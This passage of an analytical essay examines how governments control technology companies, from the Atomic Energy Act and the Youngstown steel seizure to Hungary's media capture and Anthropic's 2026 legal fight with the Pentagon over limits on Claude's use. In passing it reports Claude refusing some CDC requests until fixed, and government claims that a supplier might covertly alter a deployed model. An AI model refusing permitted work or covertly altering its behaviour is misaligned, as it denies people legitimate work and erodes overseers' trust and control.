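| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Shared development | The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, worked with companies and universities |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Voluntary guidelines | Companies began to write their own AI principles |
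| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | State expertise | The Pentagon founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Strict rules | The government banned exports of AI chips to China |

In the 1990s, the United States spent about thirteen times as much on defence as China. The ratio fell to about seven in 2010 and 3.7 in 2015. The Pentagon responded by building its own expertise, but companies were better able to compete for talent. The Navy planned a semi-autonomous combat drone, changed its requirements several times, and ended up with a drone for refuelling other aircraft.

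Technology then advanced faster. AI patents increased by 62.7% between 2021 and 2022, and in 2023 companies produced more than 70% of foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks). The government again relied on companies but imposed more rules on them. For example, it drew up a list of approved drones and stopped its agencies from buying Chinese ones.

Party politics explains these changes less well. The turn towards state expertise began in Barack Obama's second term and went furthest under Donald Trump, although one might expect a Republican to leave more to the market. Lobbying by American companies can't easily explain the chip controls, because American producers criticised them.

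The evidence is still thin because each combination of pressures occurs only once, in a single country and for a single kind of weapon. The classification of the late 2010s is also debatable. Johansen and Kruck call technological change moderate because patenting had levelled off and computing power was growing at its usual rate. But in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, and machine learning was advancing quickly. If change was strong, the theory would predict strict rules for that period instead of state expertise.

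If the theory is right, fast progress and rivalry with China would lead almost any American president to tighten control over AI companies. Strict rules alone would then be weak evidence that a president feared domestic rivals. Johansen and Kruck expect China's security state to face the same trade-off, so strict controls there would also be weak evidence of such fear.

### A monopoly by law and a failed seizure

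A democracy can take extensive control of a technology, as the United States did with nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the material for nuclear weapons and almost all the plants that produced it. The Act banned patents on inventions useful only for such weapons or material. It also made information about the weapons and material secret from the start, even if a private scientist had discovered it.

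Congress wanted this monopoly mainly to keep the technology from other countries. Fear of a private rival doesn't explain it, because the government had developed the bomb itself and no company had one. Congress also worried about the army holding too much power at home. After many scientists opposed an earlier bill that gave officers a larger role, Congress put civilians in charge and created its own committee to oversee them.

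The Commission still needed private expertise, so it paid companies such as General Electric to run its plants. In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors under licence, partly because it wanted American industry to develop nuclear power before foreign competitors did. A similar monopoly over AI would be harder to create because the government would have to take the technology away from companies that have already developed it and sold it to the public.

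Six years after the Act, President Harry Truman tried to take over the steel industry without authorization from Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, so Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep them running. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government.

Truman could have asked a court to delay the strike for 80 days under a 1947 law. But he and the unions, which supported his party, had opposed that law. Partisan interest may have influenced how he dealt with a real military problem.

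The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman, less than eight weeks after the seizure. Truman or Franklin Roosevelt, his Democratic predecessor, had appointed all nine justices. Truman believed a strike would endanger the troops, but he returned the mills at once. The workers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

The majority held that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave Truman this power. Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize companies to settle strikes. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against its will. *Youngstown* therefore protects companies much better from a president who acts alone than from one who can point to a broad statute. This distinction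 also matters for the American controls on AI model releases in 2026.

### General rules in the European Union

The European Union has chosen rules that apply to every company above a certain size. Its Digital Markets Act presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets thresholds that include a market value of at least €75 billion or annual European sales of at least €7.5 billion, and a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gatekeepers must not, for example, rank their own products unfairly above those of competitors. The AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk.

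A company can challenge its classification in court. ByteDance did so after the European Commission, the EU's executive, named it a gatekeeper, but lost in 2024.

Fear of a coup is unlikely to have motivated these rules, because the Commission has no army that could turn against it. But general rules can still be aimed at particular companies. Of the first six gatekeepers, five were American and one was Chinese. Europe had few companies of that size, which may be enough to explain the list, but it also meant that European politicians could be strict without hurting many companies at home.

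### Hungary's captured media

Some countries fall between democracy and dictatorship because an elected government has gradually weakened elections, courts and other checks, a process called democratic backsliding. Viktor Orbán governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026 and won four elections in a row. Media Pluralism Monitor's *Hungary 2026* (2026) explains that his government changed the election laws and interfered with the supply of information, and that some experts no longer considered the country a full democracy.

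Orbán's allies gained control of private media mainly by buying them. In 2018 pro-government businesspeople donated dozens of outlets to a single foundation, KESMA, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Hungary's media battlefield ahead of the 2026 election*. The government exempted KESMA's creation from competition review and supported its outlets with state advertising. Reuters' *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026) reported that the group had nearly 500 outlets, including every regional newspaper. Orbán's government denied putting pressure on the media.

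Estimates of the Hungarian government's share of the media differ widely. Columbia Journalism Review's *Hungary Got a Fresh Start. Will Its Media?* put pro-government outlets at 80% of the industry, while the Euromedia Ownership Monitor judged the government and independent media to be about equal in size. The Monitor also found that independent outlets dominated some parts of the market. The number of foreign owners fell from 57 in 2010 to 17 by April 2026, according to the Reuters Institute.

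The purchases continued until shortly before the 2026 election. In October 2025, the pro-government company Indamedia bought the tabloid Blikk with a 13-billion-forint loan from a bank owned by Lőrinc Mészáros, a former mayor of Orbán's home village who had become the country's richest man. Átlátszó's *As State Billions Have Dried Up, Fidesz’s Media Empire Is Shrinking* reports that the new owners immediately removed Blikk's editors.

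These methods resemble the sale of VKontakte to Kremlin-friendly owners, but partisan advantage explains them better than fear of a coup does. Newspapers and television stations could help Orbán win votes, and nothing suggests he expected their owners to overthrow him. He needed millions of votes throughout, so the case suggests that elections alone don't protect media companies. A supporter of selectorate theory could reply that the new election laws had reduced the number of voters he needed.

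Control of the media did not keep Viktor Orbán in power. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won a two-thirds majority on 12 April 2026, and state advertising in KESMA's outlets almost disappeared. KESMA's publisher, Mediaworks, which had lost 14 billion forints (about €40 million) the year before, announced mass layoffs and decided to turn its main daily into a weekly. It also planned to close its tabloid Bors, whose sales had fallen from about 70,000 copies a day in 2015 to 13,000 in 2025. Newspapers have lost readers in many countries, but Mediaworks could ignore the decline as long as the state bought advertising.

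The new government has undone part of the system. Komarova (2026), in *Hungary*, reports that a delegation of press freedom groups visited in the autumn and found that the government had reorganised public broadcasting, restored the national news agency's autonomy and dismantled the centralised system for placing state advertising. However, ownership was still concentrated, and the delegation wanted objective rules for future state advertising.

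Magyar's reforms could also give his own side too much influence. In June, Serdült (2026) warned in *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia* that some provisions of the public media bill could allow abuses that undermine editorial independence. On 3 December the government's supporters proposed a law that would remove the president of the competition authority on 1 January 2027, along with the vice-president who heads its decision-making council. Cseres thinks the authority neglected competition policy under Orbán, but she says removing the council's head may conflict with EU law and argues that new leaders alone won't make the authority independent.

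### How to recognise democratic control

When a democracy controls companies, the government applies general rules, gives reasons for its decisions, allows open review of them, and accepts it when courts or voters reverse them. These features help distinguish democratic control from control that serves a ruler's survival.

| Measure | General rule | Stated reasons | Open review | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
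| Atomic Energy Act | Yes | Yes | By Congress, often in secret | Congress relaxed it in 1954 |
| Steel seizure | No, the order listed companies | Yes | Yes, in court | The Supreme Court ended it |
| EU rules for gatekeepers | Yes, based mainly on size | Yes | Yes, in court | Courts can annul decisions |
| KESMA's exemption | No, it covered one merger | Only a general claim of public interest | No competition review | Voters removed the government, but KESMA still owns its outlets |

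Governments can imitate the first three features fairly easily. A legislature can write a general rule with a threshold that only one company exceeds, and China's draft export controls of October 2026 also use general criteria. China's competition regulator published detailed reasons for fining Alibaba. Turkish courts appointed the trustees who took over companies after the 2016 coup attempt, so a judge's involvement means little unless judges sometimes rule against the government.

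A court reversal is harder to fake, because the government has to lose the case and then obey the ruling. But reversals are rare, so a long period without one could mean either that officials follow the law or that judges are afraid of them. A democracy may also have good reason to hide evidence about weapons or spies, and outsiders then have to trust that an independent judge has seen it.

These features concern how a government acts, and a leader with selfish motives may still follow every procedure. They also give little indication of how long a remedy will take. The steel companies recovered their mills within eight weeks, but Hungarian voters took sixteen years to remove Orbán. An AI company that waited even one year for a court to restore its contracts might lose its best researchers and its lead over competitors.

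## What does the United States' treatment of AI companies in 2026 show?

Anthropic has been in court against the US government since March 2026, after refusing to let the Pentagon use its Claude models without limits. The government had to disclose emails, memos and sworn statements, so outsiders can examine its motives more closely than those of the Chinese or Russian authorities.

### What the Pentagon asked for

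American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these terms or see how the military used the model.

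In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets by itself. He also thought the law had fallen behind the technology. Because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, a promise to obey the law would not prevent it from using AI to combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

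The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, said that even simple limits need interpretation, and he wanted elected leaders to decide what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive".

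Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. That designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it excludes the product from specified government systems and contracts. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on directing industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that Claude was indispensable, although the first would have excluded it as dangerous.

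Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

President Donald Trump responded at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic rented computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all had military contracts, so the ban could have destroyed it if applied literally. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban. That evening OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems.

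Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. He relied on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, had written the day before. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, Hegseth had used two laws. Challenges under these laws go to different courts, and one court ruled for the company and the other for the government.

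| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage or other manipulation of an information technology product |
| Finding on free speech | The government punished protected speech | The government reacted to a refused contract term |
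| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin, whom Joe Biden appointed, held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. She also found that the official reasons looked like a pretext. The Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March. Its regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it. The law also requires officials to consider milder measures, and the record contained no evidence that they had.

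The government also changed its account of the danger. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later he no longer claimed this, and government lawyers came to argue instead that Anthropic might corrupt a future version. Meanwhile, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and according to news reports in April, the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

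Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company in alarm, and it expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stood. Lin had suspended the measures in March and now ruled against them permanently, but the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim, based partly on *Youngstown*, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

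### How much power does a supplier have over its model?

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it, both Trump appointees. Judge Karen Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented.

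The disagreement partly concerns how Claude works. Once the Pentagon has installed a version on its systems, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or read what soldiers type into it. The installed model doesn't change on its own either. To alter Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, and the Pentagon and its contractors test it before they use it.

Katsas thought this was not enough protection, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the opinion. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the incident the government stressed in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using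 the ordinary commercial version, which refused some requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

Katsas also relied on a dispute over the American operation in January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had asked about Claude's role in the operation, and Michael wrote that this made officials doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

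The majority gave no weight to Anthropic's good intentions, because the statutory definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Limiting a model's functions through training could count as manipulation even if the company did it openly and for ethical reasons.

Henderson read the same definition more narrowly. The word "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so in her view it covers only deceptive and subversive acts. She did not think Congress meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or be designated a national security threat. If she is right, the ruling gives the government strong control over every AI company that wants federal business, without having to own any of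 them.

The majority is right that a customer who needs new models depends on the people who train them, but this is true of every AI supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic could not be trusted. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, cited a "very real prospect of new red lines" at the May hearing. Katsas pressed a different point, that the model was unpredictable, which would also apply to its competitors.

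The technology industry has reason to worry about such a broad definition. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk. Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

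The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning that financial harm to one company weighed less than judicial interference with military AI "during an active military conflict". Anthropic has therefore remained excluded under the 2018 law, despite its victory in California.

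On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November, when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Morse expected the court to agree because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

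### Controls on new models

The designation governs what federal agencies and their contractors may use. In June 2026 the government also began to influence which models companies could offer to everyone else.

An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It explicitly did not create a licensing requirement. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

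Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. If officials can remove a model from the market when they object to its release, a prudent developer will ask for their permission first, even if the procedure is officially voluntary. But the argument rests on a few releases, and a company that refused a request might win in court.

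Officials had a plausible national security reason to act. Anthropic itself had restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April because of its hacking ability, and Fable 5 belonged to the same class. Anthropic had added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, but officials may have doubted that these would work. The controls affected both leading American developers, so they are harder to explain as revenge on Anthropic. Officials did treat Anthropic more harshly, though perhaps only because its model was already on sale.

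Export law is a powerful instrument for this purpose because Congress has delegated broad authority over exports to the executive. A president who uses it therefore has a stronger legal basis than Truman had when he seized the steel mills. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies in court, so judges could find an order like the one of 12 June harder to examine than the Pentagon's designation was.

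The Trump administration was still withholding information about its AI testing framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of a model's dangerous abilities could help attackers. But without published criteria, companies can't tell whether officials apply the same standard to critics and supporters.

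The Federal Trade Commission has also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. So far the inquiry looks like ordinary regulation, though Anthropic has warned that it could be expensive and force changes to its models.

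### Would any government tolerate an independent AI company?

Ben Thompson, who writes a newsletter on technology and business, offered the best-known argument that the clash was bound to happen. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, which he published days after the February announcements, can be set out in five steps:

1. Rules bind the powerful only if someone can enforce them. Thompson's example is international law, which in his view depends on which states have the strongest armies.
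2. A few technologies change what even the strongest state can do. The United States can bomb Iran, but it can't safely bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
3. AI may become at least as important as nuclear weapons. Amodei made a similar comparison himself when he likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
4. A company that builds such a technology and insists on deciding how others use it is creating a power base that could rival the US military.
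5. No government will tolerate this. Anthropic must therefore accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove Amodei.

Thompson's argument applies the theory of a rival power centre to a democracy. It is about what those who have guns will do when AI becomes powerful enough to rival the military. He acknowledged that today's models are not that powerful. He did not want the government to destroy Anthropic, and he thought Hegseth's ban on commercial activity went beyond the law.

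The fourth step is the weakest. A country with a nuclear weapon can threaten to use it, whereas Anthropic only withheld permission for two uses of a product that the Pentagon could replace. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from. As long as he does, one company's refusal is not a veto over the armed forces. It would be closer to a veto if Anthropic got so far ahead that no competitor could do the same work.

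Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who has long called for more government oversight of AI, replied in a March episode. He accepted that Thompson might be right about how powerful actors usually behave, but said a predictable action can still be wrong or unlawful. He also thought Anthropic had a good chance of winning in court, and Lin suspended the government's measures the day after Wiblin recorded the episode. The D.C. Circuit's ruling has since strengthened Thompson's case that resistance would be damaging.

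Wiblin's main objection is that officials did not behave as though they had become convinced that private companies were building something like nuclear weapons. They punished one company over a contract. If they had been convinced, they should have acted against the whole industry, since OpenAI and xAI would be no safer just because they had offered the Pentagon looser terms. They would also have worked to prevent leaks to China, proposed legislation and tried to keep AI researchers on their side.

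A defender of Thompson could answer that the government didn't need to attack companies that had already submitted, since making an example of one might be enough to discipline the others. This is reasonable, but it changes the theory. A ruler who fears what companies are able to do can't rely on a promise of obedience, because a company that obeys today could refuse once it is stronger. If the ruler reacts only to defiance, he may simply dislike being defied rather than fear what companies could do.

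The release controls came after Wiblin's reply and partly weaken his objection, because they also affected OpenAI. But they concerned the public's use of new models, and in Anthropic's case they lasted less than three weeks. A government that feared the companies themselves would have had more reason to restrict the companies' private use of their best models.

Wiblin also answered Luckey's argument that Anthropic's limits were undemocratic. He agreed that the Pentagon might reasonably prefer a supplier without such limits, but saw this as a reason to end the contract. In his view, a democracy must let people decline work they oppose without facing ruin. He cited a YouGov/Economist poll in which almost twice as many Americans favoured letting AI companies limit how the armed forces use their products as favoured letting the armed forces use them as they choose. The poll makes it harder to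 present the Pentagon's demand as the will of the people, though it doesn't settle who should have authority over the armed forces.

### Four readings of the government's motives

| Reading | Choice of target | Instruments | Courts' findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procurement | Anthropic refused a term that the Pentagon wanted in all AI contracts | Explains ending the contract, but not the wider bans | Lin accepted that the Pentagon may change supplier |
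| National security | Weak fit, since every supplier can retrain its model | Explains exclusion from military systems and the release controls | The D.C. majority found "ample support"; Lin found signs of pretext |
| Political punishment | Anthropic had criticised officials in public | Explains the government-wide order and the ban on commercial activity | Lin found retaliation; the D.C. majority did not |
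| Fear of a rival power centre | Fits Anthropic's defiance, but not the lenient treatment of similar companies | Could explain an attempt to cut Anthropic off from its business partners | Neither court ruled on this motive |

Procurement best explains how the dispute began. The "any lawful use" rule applied to every AI supplier, and a military buyer has an interest in not needing a supplier's permission. Michael recalled that in December Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception. An officer in the middle of an operation would understandably dislike having to make that call. But procurement doesn't explain why Trump's order also covered agencies with no need for autonomous weapons, such as the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency.

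The national security reading has more support in the case of the exclusion from military systems. The two courts examined different laws, so they could reach different results without contradicting each other. The D.C. majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252. Their findings on motive are harder to reconcile, because Katsas considered the exclusion a response to a rejected contract term, whereas Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions.

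Lin's account fits the sequence of events better on this point. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and nobody in the government described them as a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement, and Michael cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo as one reason the risk had grown. The D.C. judges were reviewing a narrower measure, and they deferred more to the Pentagon's judgement because of the war. Even so, political punishment is the best explanation for the measures that went beyond military systems.

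The evidence for a partisan motive is weaker. Trump's description of Anthropic as "radical left" suggests one, and Amodei told his staff that the government disliked the company partly for not supporting the president. But Amodei was not a neutral observer, and the government kept looking for ways to work with Anthropic.

The officials' conduct suggests that they wanted Claude on their own terms and were not especially afraid of Anthropic, although some of their language does suggest fear of a rival. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and Trump wrote that "WE will decide the fate of our Country". In court, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract said. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms could not have removed the danger. Yet Michael's email of 4 March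 shows that he was trying to finish a contract. The email is better evidence of what officials believed than the lawyers' argument, because he wrote it before Anthropic sued.

Nothing in the court record suggests that Trump thought Anthropic could remove him from office. The government objected to a limit on its authority over the armed forces, and an elected leader can defend that authority without fearing that he will lose power. But punishing a critic can discourage future rivals, whether or not anyone intends it. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers.

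### Should the government own the companies?

If AI becomes as powerful as Thompson expects, the government could try to own the companies that build it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would lead the most advanced AI development by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could protect such a technology from foreign spies or be trusted to command it. He expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than outright nationalisation. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. This programme would also work through contracts with private companies.

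Supporters of a state project also hope it would give elected leaders control over decisions. Whether it would depends on who controls the project. A president who commanded the country's only advanced AI would face fewer checks, a risk described in the research on AI-enabled coups. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a project of this size would also be hard to hide and might provoke China to sabotage it.

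After *Youngstown*, a president would almost certainly need authorisation from Congress to nationalise an AI company. The Defense Production Act probably doesn't provide it, since the Act chiefly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', and Congress let the Act's powers to requisition property lapse in 1953. Even Hegseth's narrower threat to use the Act might have failed. The Act's regulations let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were among those terms.

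Compensation would also be very expensive. An employee share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI alone at $500 billion, roughly half of annual US defence spending.

Buying a company would not secure everything that makes it valuable. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from other companies, so the government would also need those companies to keep cooperating. Researchers could resign, and employees of OpenAI and Google have already filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. case, even though their employers compete with it.

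The government has cheaper ways to gain influence than nationalisation. In 2025 it obtained a golden share in US Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants or moving the headquarters abroad, and took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. It excluded Claude from military systems and took two models off the market without buying any shares in Anthropic. But these powers mostly let officials block a company's actions. They are much less useful for making researchers build a model the company doesn't want to build, and nationalisation might not achieve that either.
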